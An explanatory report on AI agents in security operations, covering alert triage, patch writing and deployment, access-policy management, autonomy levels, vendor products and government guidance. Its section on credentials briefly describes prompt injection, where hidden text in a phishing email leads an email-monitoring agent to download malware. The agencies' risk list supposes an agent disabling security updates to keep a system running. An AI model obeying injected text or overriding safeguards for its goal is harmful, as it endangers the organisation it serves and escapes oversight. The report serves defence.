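# AI agents in enterprise security operations: patching, policy enforcement, compliance monitoring and the control of their access

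## Security operations and the work being given to AI agents

Security operations is the daily work of defending an organisation's computers, accounts and data. In a large organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) does most of this work. This team watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Since 2025 the big software makers have been selling these teams AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, data and permissions so that they can choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Some of these agents only write advice. Others close alerts, draft fixes for faulty code or create rules about who may sign in, which requires access that organisations normally give only to trusted staff.

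Researchers have been building such agents for slightly longer. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. It concludes that the field's agents can act, but that their authority does not yet have clear bounds and outsiders cannot yet audit their behaviour. This conclusion is about research systems, but a company that buys a commercial agent still has to ask what the agent can change and how to find out afterwards what it did.

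### What a security team does

A security team's day starts with alerts. Laptops, servers, mail systems and cloud services all write logs, which are time-stamped records of events such as sign-ins, new files and programs starting. Detection software compares the logs with rules for suspicious activity and raises an alert when something matches. Employees add to the alerts by reporting suspicious emails, and Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of those reports are false alarms. Someone therefore has to do alert triage, which means deciding which alerts are real threats and which the team can close.

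If an alert looks real, an analyst investigates which account the attacker used, which machines they reached and whether they took any data. The analyst often has to contain the intrusion before the investigation is complete, by cutting a laptop off from the network or ending a stolen session.

The remaining work is slower and mostly preventive, and the SOC often shares it with IT and compliance staff. Remediation means removing a weakness with a patch (an update that corrects the faulty software), a configuration change or a temporary block. Access rules need constant updating as people join, leave and change jobs. One such rule, a conditional access policy, sets who may sign in to what, from which device and under which conditions. Compliance monitoring means continuously checking that the required controls are in place and keeping the evidence, because auditors want proof that covers the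 whole year and not only the day of their visit.

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its paper *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists uses for AI under each function, from answering staff questions about policy to planning the order in which to restore systems after an attack.

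Vendors' main argument for AI that acts, rather than only answering questions, is speed. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that lasted roughly fourteen days, and comparable activity about a year later that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the defence, and two campaigns are too few to establish a trend. But an 85-minute attack can easily be over before an analyst with a full queue opens the alert.

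### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own returns one response to one prompt, while an agent, as Nie and colleagues describe it, runs in a loop in which it observes the current state, picks an action, executes it, and uses the result to pick the next one. They also found that authors use "agent" for anything from a single model with a tool attached to a team of models with separate planners and critics. For security work, it helps to look at five parts of an agent.

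The model reads the material and chooses each step. The tools are the operations it can call. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists the tools of one commercial agent, which can search the customer's logs, look up internet addresses and file fingerprints in Google's threat database, explain what a typed command does, and reconstruct which programs on a machine started which others.

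Memory holds what the agent has found so far in a case, and sometimes carries over between cases. Microsoft says an analyst using its triage agent can correct a verdict on a reported email in ordinary language and save the correction as a lesson, which the agent then applies to similar emails. This makes the memory useful, but a bad lesson keeps affecting verdicts long after the analyst who wrote it has forgotten it.

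The trigger is whatever starts the agent. Google's triage agent starts by default five minutes after an alert, to let late log entries arrive. Other agents run on a timer, or only when an administrator presses a button. Finally, the agent's permissions determine what it can read and change. Two agents with the same model and tools can carry very different risks if one has read-only access.

### One sign-in, handled three ways

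Security teams automated parts of their work long before language models, so a report on agents should say exactly what they add. Suppose that at 03:10 someone uses the correct password to sign in as an employee in the accounting department, from a country where the company has no staff.

A script is a short program that does the same thing every time. For example, a script can lock an account within a second of a sign-in from a country outside an approved list, and email the SOC. It would also lock out a sales director on holiday in one of those countries, and it would miss an attacker who signed in through a rented server in an approved country.

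A response playbook is a longer, fixed procedure with branches that the team agrees on in advance and runs in automation software. In this example, the playbook looks up the network address in a list of known bad addresses, checks whether the device belongs to the company, and checks the staff calendar for travel. If at least two of the three results are suspicious, the playbook ends the account's sessions and forces a password change. If only one is, an analyst gets the case. Anyone can read the playbook beforehand and know what it will do, but it can't follow up a clue that the team didn't anticipate.

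The agent receives the same alert and is asked to establish whether an attacker controls the account. It pulls the last month of sign-ins and finds none from abroad. It then checks what happened next in the session and finds a four-minute-old mailbox rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. This leads it to search for the email that captured the password, and it finds that two colleagues received the same email. The agent chose each search based on the previous result, rather than following steps an engineer had written. It then either ends the sessions itself or asks an analyst to do it, depending on its permissions and how the team has set it up.

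Jon Ramsey, who runs cloud security at Google, drew the same contrast when he presented a Google agent that fetches background on user accounts. According to SecurityBrief US, analysts used to collect that information by hand or with pre-built scripts, whereas the agent can decide which information to collect based on the alert.

An agent's flexibility makes it less predictable than a playbook. Six national cyber agencies point out in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may take different actions even when the prompts look identical. A team can test a playbook branch by branch, but it can test an agent only on examples, which may not resemble the next case.

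### Credentials, permissions and the text an agent reads

A permission is a right to do a particular thing in a particular system. To triage phishing reports, Microsoft's agent needs permission to read basic security data, to read emails and the information about them, and to manage alerts. The last of these lets it close alerts, but none of them would let it switch off a server.

A credential is a password, cryptographic key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. A token is a string of characters that the system issues after a sign-in and accepts for a limited time in place of the password. Anyone who presents a valid credential, even a stolen one, gets the permissions that go with it.

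A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so the program can work at night or after its owner has left the company. Agents need something similar. Customers using Microsoft's triage agent can create a new identity for it, which Microsoft recommends, or connect an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. The choice also affects investigations, because log entries record which account acted. If an agent shares an account with a human administrator, an investigator can't tell from the account name alone which of them made a change.

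Older software on a service account has all of these problems too, but prompt injection is new with language models. In this attack, someone places text in data that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because the model receives both its operator's orders and the email it is supposed to examine as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker only has to send the email, and doesn't need a password or access to the agent's account.

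Security agents are particularly exposed to injected instructions because much of the text they must read closely comes from attackers, including suspicious emails, the names of malicious files and the commands intruders type. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend filtering for such instructions but say that input controls can only partially mitigate the risk. The harm from instructions that get through depends on what the agent has permission to do and whether a person must approve its actions before they take effect.

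### Four levels of autonomy

How far a person stands in between can be set out as four levels:

1. The agent suggests. It writes advice, and a person does the work.
2. The agent prepares a change for approval. It builds the actual patch or policy, and nothing takes effect until a person accepts it.
3. The agent acts and reports. It makes the change itself, and a person looks at the result afterwards and can reverse it where reversal is possible.
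4. The agent acts unattended. It makes the change and nobody is due to look. There may be a log entry, for anyone who later has a reason to search for it.

Unattended actions, in the wider sense of actions an agent completes without a person approving them first, occur at both level 3 and level 4. The levels differ in whether someone checks the result, which depends as much on the customer's staff as on the software.

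*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes another scale, with five levels from fully manual work to a SOC with minimal human involvement. Level 3 is labelled "Human-in-the-Loop", although analysts at that level step in only in exceptional cases. Many readers would take the phrase to mean that a human approves each action, so it is useful to ask what the human does, and when, in any product with a human "in the loop".

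The levels apply to actions, so a single agent can operate at several of them. It might delete a spam email by itself but ask before locking the chief executive's account.

### Where the main products stand

The placements that follow are based on the makers' own documents, which show what a product is designed to do but are not evidence of how well it works.

Microsoft (2025) announced its first Security Copilot agents in March 2025, six of its own and five from partner companies, with previews from April. One of them, the Vulnerability Remediation Agent, works at level 1 in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's manual, *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, the agent ranks weaknesses and writes step-by-step instructions, and an administrator starts every run by hand. The button for marking a fix as applied only records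 that a person says they did the work, and changes nothing on any device. The announcement says the agent "expedites Windows OS patches with admin approval", which suggests level 2, and this mismatch is a reason to trust manuals over launch posts.

OpenAI's Codex Security is a clearer case of level 2. It finds weaknesses in a customer's source code and grew out of a research agent named Aardvark, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). The agent first builds a threat model, which describes where an attacker could get in and what the code trusts. The customer can edit this model. The agent then searches for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment, and drafts a patch. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page states that a person reviews the patch and that the agent does not modify code automatically.

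OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (individual code changes) from outside testers in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. OpenAI also says that false positives fell by more than half during the test period, but it gives no starting rate, so buyers can't tell from this figure how many findings are wrong today.

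Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent works at two levels, acting and reporting where the action is harmless and preparing a change where it is not. Every 24 hours it looks for new users and applications that no access policy covers. By default, it creates new policies without asking, in a report-only mode that records what a policy would have done and blocks nobody. Customers can require approval for these policies too. Microsoft states that the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves. (Microsoft has also run a trial of how accurately administrators work with this agent, which is part of the evidence on policy enforcement.) Microsoft says its Device Offboarding Agent, which looks for stale devices, also needs an administrator's approval before it removes any.

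The Security Alert Triage Agent, formerly the Phishing Triage Agent, goes further than any of these. It starts automatically when a supported alert appears, then leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real or closes the alert if it classifies it as false. Microsoft has made phishing triage generally available, but triage of cloud and identity alerts is still in preview. The agent is nominally at level 3 because each verdict comes with a written explanation and a diagram of the steps behind it, and analysts can filter the queue for its cases.

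In practice it may well be level 4. Microsoft promotes the agent as resolving false alarms in the background and tagging them "so analysts don't have to sort through each one manually". A team that uses it this way stops looking at the closed alerts and reading the explanations. Closing an alert breaks nothing, but if the alert was real, it gives the attacker more time. Microsoft's trials of phishing triage mainly measure other things, such as speed in simulated phishing scenarios, and human review needs separate discussion.

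According to the manual, Google's triage agent gives a verdict, a confidence level and suggested next steps but goes no further, which puts it at level 1. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes more ambitious uses. It says the agent can help automate alert closure and remediation, and it presents a preview feature that joins agents to fixed playbooks, in which the agent investigates and the playbook supplies predictable response steps. Once a team connects the two, a verdict can lead to an action, and the level depends on what the team wrote into the playbook. Ramsey and Chakravarty promise that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions" but don't list them.

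Microsoft has since moved in the same direction with Perception, a platform announced on 17 November 2026. Some of its agents simulate attacks, some detect and investigate them, and others fix weaknesses. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports Microsoft as saying that playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but that teams must approve high-impact actions.

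Vendors' figures give at best a rough indication of how much security teams use these agents. Google says its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. However, a few large companies can produce a great many alerts, so the total does not show how many customers use the agent. In November 2025 Microsoft began including Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, one of its business subscriptions, according to its *Agents built into your workflow* (2025). This makes the agents available to many more organisations but does not show how many have switched them on.

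### The advice of six cyber agencies

Governments have been more cautious than the vendors. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

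The document is advice, with no legal force of its own. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and declines liability for any loss that results from relying on it. The agencies illustrate most of the risks with invented scenarios rather than reported incidents, so the guidance is better evidence of what experienced defenders worry about than of how often these things happen. They group the risks into five classes:

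- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task requires, because anyone who gains control of the agent, or of a tool it depends on, gains that access too.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way a team sets an agent up, for example if the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks are those of an agent doing something nobody intended, such as disabling security updates because its goal is to keep a system running without restarts.
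- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside components, along which one error or one malicious tool can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of decisions and bulky, fragmented logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who should answer for it.

Besides a long list of controls, many of them limits outside the model, the agencies recommend that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the products, since an agent that reads employees' email or decides which alerts no human will see is not doing a low-risk and non-sensitive task in the ordinary sense.

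ASD's ACSC is less strict in its guide to AI in cyber defence. It suggests automating triage and running several response playbooks at once, at machine speed, but asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Installing a patch plainly requires approval under that rule because it changes the state of a system. Security teams could reasonably disagree about whether closing an alert does, since it changes only the state of a queue.

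## Patching by AI agents

Security staff use "patching" for two jobs. One is installing an existing patch on every laptop and server that runs the software. The other is writing the patch, which means changing the program's source code to remove the flaw. A company that uses Windows installs Microsoft's patches every month but never writes them, since only Microsoft can change that code. For programs its own developers wrote, the company has to write the patches as well as install them.

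AI agents have progressed much further in writing patches than in installing them. In August 2025, the systems in an American government contest wrote working patches without human help, while Microsoft's agent for deploying patches cannot install them itself. The most likely reason is that mistakes in installation do more harm. A reviewer can reject a bad draft while it is still in the code repository, but a bad patch installed on 5,000 machines can stop a company from working within minutes.

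### How far behind organisations are

Most organisations are slow to install patches, and they became slower in 2025. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* treats these flaws as critical, and found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Software flaws have also overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in. Attackers started with a flaw in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data and with a stolen credential in 13%.

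*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail on the slowdown. Abbasi writes for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records and sells software for fixing flaws. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 200 laptops is 200 instances. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. But the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days because the 9 days appear to refer to single instances, whereas the 43 days refer to full resolution, which requires an organisation to fix every affected machine.

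If each fix takes as long as before, the problem must be the number of fixes needed. Abbasi reports that instances of CISA-listed flaws grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years, and that organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year. The better-run organisations patched 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all instances patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

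Abbasi concludes that manual patching cannot catch up, and that organisations need systems that fix confirmed flaws without waiting for a person. Qualys sells such systems. His data show a growing queue, although some of the growth could come from Qualys scanning more machines. The data include no test of whether an AI agent would shorten the queue. Verizon's report, as Abbasi quotes it, suggests that there may be a limit to how fast any process can go if it depends on human triage, approvals and change windows (the agreed hours in which staff may restart systems). An agent that only decides which flaw to fix first would help with triage but not with approvals or change windows.

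### Installing a vendor's patch

Patching a newly announced Windows flaw across a company's 5,000 laptops involves seven steps: find, rank, test, stage, deploy, verify and, if something goes wrong, roll back.

Finding the machines that need patches is the easy part of patching. Scanners did this long before language models, by comparing the software version on each laptop with a public list of known flaws, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent gets its list of flaws from one such scanner, Defender Vulnerability Management.

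The agent's main job is to rank flaws. A scan of a large company can return thousands of them, and its staff may have time to fix only a few dozen. Microsoft says the agent weighs factors such as how many devices have the flaw, how exposed those devices are, and the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which goes up to 10. The agent then writes a summary of the likely impact and instructions for the fix. If a Windows flaw scores 9.0 or more, the agent recommends sending the update to devices immediately.

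But a CVSS score mainly describes how severe a flaw is, not how likely it is to be attacked this week. A team that strictly followed the 9.0 threshold would patch a 9.8 flaw that nobody has managed to exploit before a 7.5 flaw that criminals are using today, even though the 7.5 flaw deserves attention first.

People carry out the next three steps with advice from the agent. First, someone tests the patch by installing it on a few laptops that resemble the rest and checking that the accounting software still opens. The company then stages the rollout, applying the patch to a small group of computers and expanding to more only if nothing breaks. Microsoft calls these groups update rings, and the agent's instructions explain how to use them. Finally, an administrator deploys the patch.

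Ordinary automation, rather than an AI agent, installs patches without a person approving each one. For example, Microsoft has described an Intune feature that detects a newer version of an application in a catalogue and updates it on the devices an administrator has chosen. Windows Autopatch, another Microsoft service, lets administrators decide which types of Windows update to approve automatically and which by hand. Fixed automation suits this work because installing an update is much the same operation on every laptop. A language model would have little to decide, and its unpredictability would bring no benefit.

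After deployment, someone has to check that the patch was installed, because some laptops will be switched off, out of disk space or waiting for a restart. Autopatch has a report that lists the target update and the installed update for each device. The agent records much less. According to Microsoft, its logs cover its own runs and any permission failures, but not which flaws it found or when anyone fixed them. Its only record of a fix is an administrator's manual mark that the fix was applied, and a company that removes the agent loses those marks. An auditor would have to get proof of patching from the devices.

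The last step is rollback, returning a system to its state before the change. Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* explains that an administrator can pause an update to keep it from reaching more devices, but that pausing "does not roll back devices that have already installed it". Someone still has to remove the update from those devices, and a laptop that no longer starts can't receive an instruction to remove it.

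The agent's permissions fit its modest role. In its setup instructions from May 2026, Microsoft asks for read access only and gives the agent its own identity. Earlier versions ran under the account of whoever set up the agent. An attacker who took over the newer version could learn which laptops are vulnerable but could not change any of them. The agent also could not clear firewall logs, as a user asks an update agent to do in the six cyber agencies' example. It does not cover machines that run Windows Server. Websites, mail systems and other services reachable from the internet usually run on servers, so for many companies the agent leaves out the machines where a late patch is most dangerous.

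It is hard to say how many organisations go further than this with other products. Richter (2026), in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, writes that organisations mostly keep automated remediation in an observation mode or tightly restricted. He is an executive at a security vendor and offers no data, but the documents for Microsoft's agent fit his description.

### The CrowdStrike failure

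The best-known bad automatic update, which did not involve an AI agent, came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers of Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The file contained new patterns for Falcon to look for. On Windows, it caused Falcon to read memory outside the area it was supposed to use. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

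CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of those already crashing could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand, which took days in large organisations.

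Two safeguards failed to stop the faulty file. CrowdStrike ran such files through an automated checker before release, but a bug in the checker let this one pass. Many customers had also set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind so that others would run into any problems first. This setting applied to new versions of the program but not to pattern files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once.

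A staged rollout would have limited the damage even though nobody knew what was wrong with the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since said it releases these files in stages. An AI agent that deploys patches needs the same protection, and may need it more, because it could choose the wrong patch or the wrong machines as well as pass on a bad file.

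### Writing a new patch

The other job starts with source code. Nie and colleagues write that a repair agent has to locate the defect, write a patch, run tests and preserve the program's existing behavior. In practice, the agent works in a loop. It changes a few lines and rebuilds the program, and if the build fails, it reads the error message and tries again. If the build succeeds, it runs the program on the input that used to trigger the flaw, and starts over if the program crashes. Language models do well at this kind of work because each attempt gets quick, objective feedback.

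The largest public test so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The final took place in August 2025. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second and won $3 million, says the rules required the systems to run without any human interaction. Teams scored points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy.

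The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Those rates, 86% and 68%, were up from 37% and 25% at the semi-final a year earlier. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so articles from the time have lower percentages. DARPA's text also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. It is a share of all 63, and the systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

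These are strong results, but they combine the work of seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any of them found it. A company would normally run a single system, which would find and patch fewer flaws. However, language models have improved a lot since the contest, which was more than a year ago, so a system built today would probably do better than any of the seven.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in programs written in C and twelve in programs written in Java. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched eleven of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, whereas DARPA saw similar success rates in both languages on the planted flaws. Six flaws are too few to conclude much from, and the maintainers of one C program found and patched its flaw themselves at about the same time. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that success on planted flaws carries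 over to real ones.

DARPA says that the systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and that each competition task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost of one success of any kind, including proving that a flaw exists or assessing a bug report, rather than a patch specifically. The same slides give total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, which is about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted and real, that the systems patched. This overstates the cost for one buyer, because seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws. The true cost of a patch is probably between $152 and $6,600.

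The commercial and company-run agents that followed leave the final decision to a person. Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. The agent can run a program in a debugger, test it with random inputs to make it crash (fuzzing), and have a second model compare the old and new code for unintended changes. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project's maintainers, which puts CodeMender at level 2, where the agent prepares a change and a person accepts it. The 72 fixes exclude drafts that reviewers rejected, so the figure can't be used to work out how often the agent's patches are correct.

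OpenAI's Codex Security works at the same level. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a system codenamed MDASH, in which a panel of specialised AI agents looks for flaws, checks that they are real and helps fix them. The word "helps" leaves open how much of the fixing the agents do.

A patch from any of these agents is only new source code. It protects users only after the software's maker releases it and they install it. Faster patch writing could lengthen the queue that Verizon and Qualys measured, because agents that find and fix more flaws give users more updates to install.

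### Patches that stop the attack and are still wrong

Suppose that a program opens image files and sets aside enough memory for a picture 4,096 pixels wide. If the file contains a wider picture, the program writes past the end of that memory, and an attacker can use this to take over the computer. The developers have one malicious file, which contains a picture 70,000 pixels wide. An agent could write any of these three patches:

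- Refuse pictures wider than 60,000 pixels. This stops the malicious file, but an attacker only has to make a new one that is 50,000 pixels wide.
- Refuse pictures wider than 1,000 pixels. This closes the hole and also locks out most of the users' holiday photos.
- Refuse pictures that are wider than the memory allows. This is the correct fix.

All three patches pass the obvious test of opening the malicious file again without crashing the program. The program's existing tests would catch the error in the second patch if one of them used a large photo. They would probably miss the error in the first, because developers rarely write tests for pictures 50,000 pixels wide. ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google’s Project Fortify* makes the same point about the second kind of error. Repeating the attack against the patched version is not enough, because a patch that also blocks legitimate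 requests turns a security problem into an outage.

Yu and colleagues, in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), collected 209 past flaws from 20 software projects and had three AI repair systems write patches for them. Developers often add new tests when they fix a flaw, and these tests reflect what they learned about its cause. The AI systems did not see the new tests. More than 40% of the patches that stopped the known attack and passed the old tests failed the new ones.

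The 40% may include patches that did close the hole, because some of the developers' tests check a choice that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which error message the program shows. But a patch can also pass those tests and still be wrong in a way the developers didn't think of. The result suggests that success rates based only on the known attack and the old tests may be much too high.

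The gap between passing a benchmark's tests and fixing the problem appears smaller for ordinary bugs than for security flaws. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined AI-written patches for a widely used set of programming tasks and found that 7.8% of those the benchmark had counted as correct failed the developers' complete set of tests. Security flaws are probably harder to patch because attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for cases that the fix missed.

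Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025), a set of 136 flaws in C and C++ programs, uses stronger checks. It fuzzes each patched program again and compares its behaviour with that of a version that human developers fixed. Fuzzing can expose the first patch in the example above, since a fuzzer may well try a width of 50,000. The comparison would expose the second, but it requires a correct fix. A newly found flaw doesn't have one yet, so a reviewer who understands the program has to check the patch instead.

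The reviewer also needs a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw. DARPA's slides show that three of the eleven patches for real flaws came without one. Such a patch may be good, but the reviewer has no such input to run against the patched code and has to judge the patch by reading the code.

### When to patch automatically

In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advises government bodies, critical infrastructure providers and large companies to rapidly patch or mitigate flaws of all severities in internet-facing services. They should do this automatically where a faulty patch is unlikely enough or where staff can easily undo it. The Directorate also asks boards to accept occasional short outages of these services caused by faulty patches. It recommends buying from suppliers that keep security patches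 separate from optional new features, since a small patch is less likely to break something.

A company can follow both the July advice and the Directorate's own guide to AI in cyber defence, although they seem to conflict because the guide calls for a person to approve actions that change a system's state. The July advice is about automatic patching, which doesn't need an AI agent. Fixed software can install patches under rules that people have agreed on in advance. The July advice also recommends AI for finding and confirming flaws in an organisation's own code, under human supervision, but does not suggest that AI should choose what to install.

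The Directorate's reason for the advice is that attackers with AI can develop a working attack within hours. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an example, software that Google found in November 2026 on a server left open to the internet. It compared popular website software before and after each security fix to work out what the fix had repaired. It then wrote an attack and launched it at websites still running the old version, without a person approving any of it. Publishing a patch has always given attackers a hint about the flaw, but comparing versions used to take a skilled person a lot of time, which gave everyone else some time to install the patch.

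So an organisation has to weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of waiting. A simple comparison captures most of it. Patch at once if

chance of a bad patch × outage cost × share of machines hit before rollback

is less than

daily chance of exploitation × days saved × breach cost.

The first line is the expected cost of installing the patch immediately. The second is the expected cost of leaving the flaw open while staff test the patch.

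Suppose a retailer runs its web shop on several hundred servers (all numbers in this example are invented). Two percent of patches break something, and an outage on all the servers would cost $2 million. Without staging, every server gets the patch before anyone notices a problem, so patching at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × $2,000,000 × 1, or $40,000. Testing takes 14 days, and the chance that an attacker gets in through the flaw is 0.05% a day. A breach would cost $4 million, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.0005 × 14 × $4,000,000, or $28,000. The retailer should test first, though the difference is small.

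The table shows what happens when some of the invented inputs change.

| Case | Cost of patching at once | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers, no staging | $40,000 | $28,000 | Test first |
| Staged rollout, 5% of servers hit before rollback | $2,000 | $28,000 | Patch at once |
| No staging, attack code is public, 0.2% chance of exploitation a day | $40,000 | $112,000 | Patch at once |
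| Staged rollout, servers not reachable from the internet, 0.001% chance a day | $2,000 | $560 | Test first |

Staging makes the biggest difference of the inputs the retailer controls, because it cuts the cost of a bad patch to one-twentieth. Each extra day it takes adds only $2,000 to the cost of waiting. But staging works only if the retailer can roll the patch back. In a failure like CrowdStrike's, the first servers would stay down until a technician reached them, so the outage would cost more than the retailer expected.

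The daily chance of exploitation matters as much, and the retailer can't control it. Without staging, the answer changes at about 0.07% a day, or one chance in 1,400. Nobody can estimate the chance of exploitation precisely, and it can jump overnight when someone publishes attack code or CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. The last row supports limiting the Directorate's advice to internet-facing services, because a flaw that attackers can hardly reach may not justify even a small risk of an outage.

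The comparison slightly understates the case for patching at once because it assumes that two weeks of testing would catch every bad patch. If testing caught only half of them, the retailer would face $20,000 of the $40,000 cost either way. Patching at once would then add only the other $20,000, compared with $28,000 for waiting, so it would be cheaper even without staging. Multiplying the daily risk by the number of days also gives wrong results when the risk is high. A 5% daily chance over 43 days comes to 215%, when the correct figure is about 89%.

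When an AI agent writes the patch, both the cost and the benefit of installing it at once change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of these patches break something and that the retailer uses the staged rollout. Installing one at once then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $2,000,000 × 0.05, or $20,000, which is still below the $28,000 benefit. But suppose also that 40% of the patches stop the known attack and leave the flaw open to a slightly different one. Installing the patch then removes only 60% of the danger, so the benefit of hurrying falls to $16,800 and the retailer should have someone review the patch first. A staged rollout doesn't catch these incomplete patches, because the servers that receive them keep running normally.

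An agent could also supply the inputs to the comparison by checking whether a service is reachable from the internet and whether attack code is circulating. Microsoft's agent already does a similar ranking. But if a company deploys patches automatically based on the agent's estimate, the agent is in effect deciding what to install, even though it has read-only access and fixed software does the installing. The company should therefore treat the agent's ranking as an action that needs its own checks, not as advice.

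## Policy enforcement and compliance monitoring by AI agents

Unlike a patch, which changes a machine once, an access policy applies to every sign-in until someone edits it, so a mistake can lock staff out or leave a gap for attackers for months before anyone notices. Companies also have to convince customers and auditors that their policies work. Vendors now sell AI agents for both managing policies and demonstrating compliance. The agents are most useful for finding gaps in policies, and least trustworthy when they attest that controls they changed themselves work.

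### Four separate acts

Suppose a company has a rule that anyone who opens the payroll system must use an encrypted laptop and multifactor authentication (MFA), which means giving a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, besides the password. The rule involves four acts that product descriptions often run together:

- Writing the policy means deciding that payroll needs this protection and turning the decision into settings that software can apply.
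- Enforcing it means refusing a sign-in to payroll from an unencrypted laptop.
- Checking it means finding out whether the policy covers everyone it should, for example by looking for people who reached payroll without MFA.
- Attesting to it means telling an auditor or customer that the policy held throughout a period, and taking responsibility for that statement.

An agent's mistakes affect different people depending on the task. A poorly drafted policy wastes reviewers' time, while incorrect enforcement keeps staff from working. If a compliance check is wrong, a security gap stays open, and an incorrect attestation of compliance misleads customers who cannot verify it themselves.

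### Why fixed rules do the enforcing

Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins, shows how enforcement normally works. When an employee signs in, Entra compares the account, application, device and location with the conditions of every active policy. If a policy's conditions are met, Entra applies its controls, such as blocking the sign-in or asking for MFA. The same facts always produce the same result, and an administrator can work it out beforehand.

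A language model would be worse than fixed rules at deciding whether to allow a sign-in. It would add delay and cost to every sign-in, and it could treat two identical sign-ins differently. It would also be open to prompt injection, for instance through the name of a device. If a fixed rule locks an employee out, the help desk can name the rule, whereas a model's later explanation may not give the real reason for its decision.

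Fixed access rules protect only the accounts and applications they cover. If no policy covers a new account, Microsoft Entra lets it in with a password alone. Large companies accumulate dozens of overlapping policies, many written by people who have since left, and finding the gaps means checking them all against the current staff list. An AI agent can do this checking without taking part in sign-in decisions.

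### Gaps, merges and rollouts

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent runs daily and might find, for example, twelve people who joined through an acquisition and were never added to the group covered by the MFA policy. It also flags policies with unusually many exceptions, which can leave gaps, and policies with no exceptions, which can lock everyone out. Administrators can give it instructions in ordinary language. Microsoft's example is an instruction to exclude a "Break Glass" group, the emergency accounts that must work when all others fail, from MFA.

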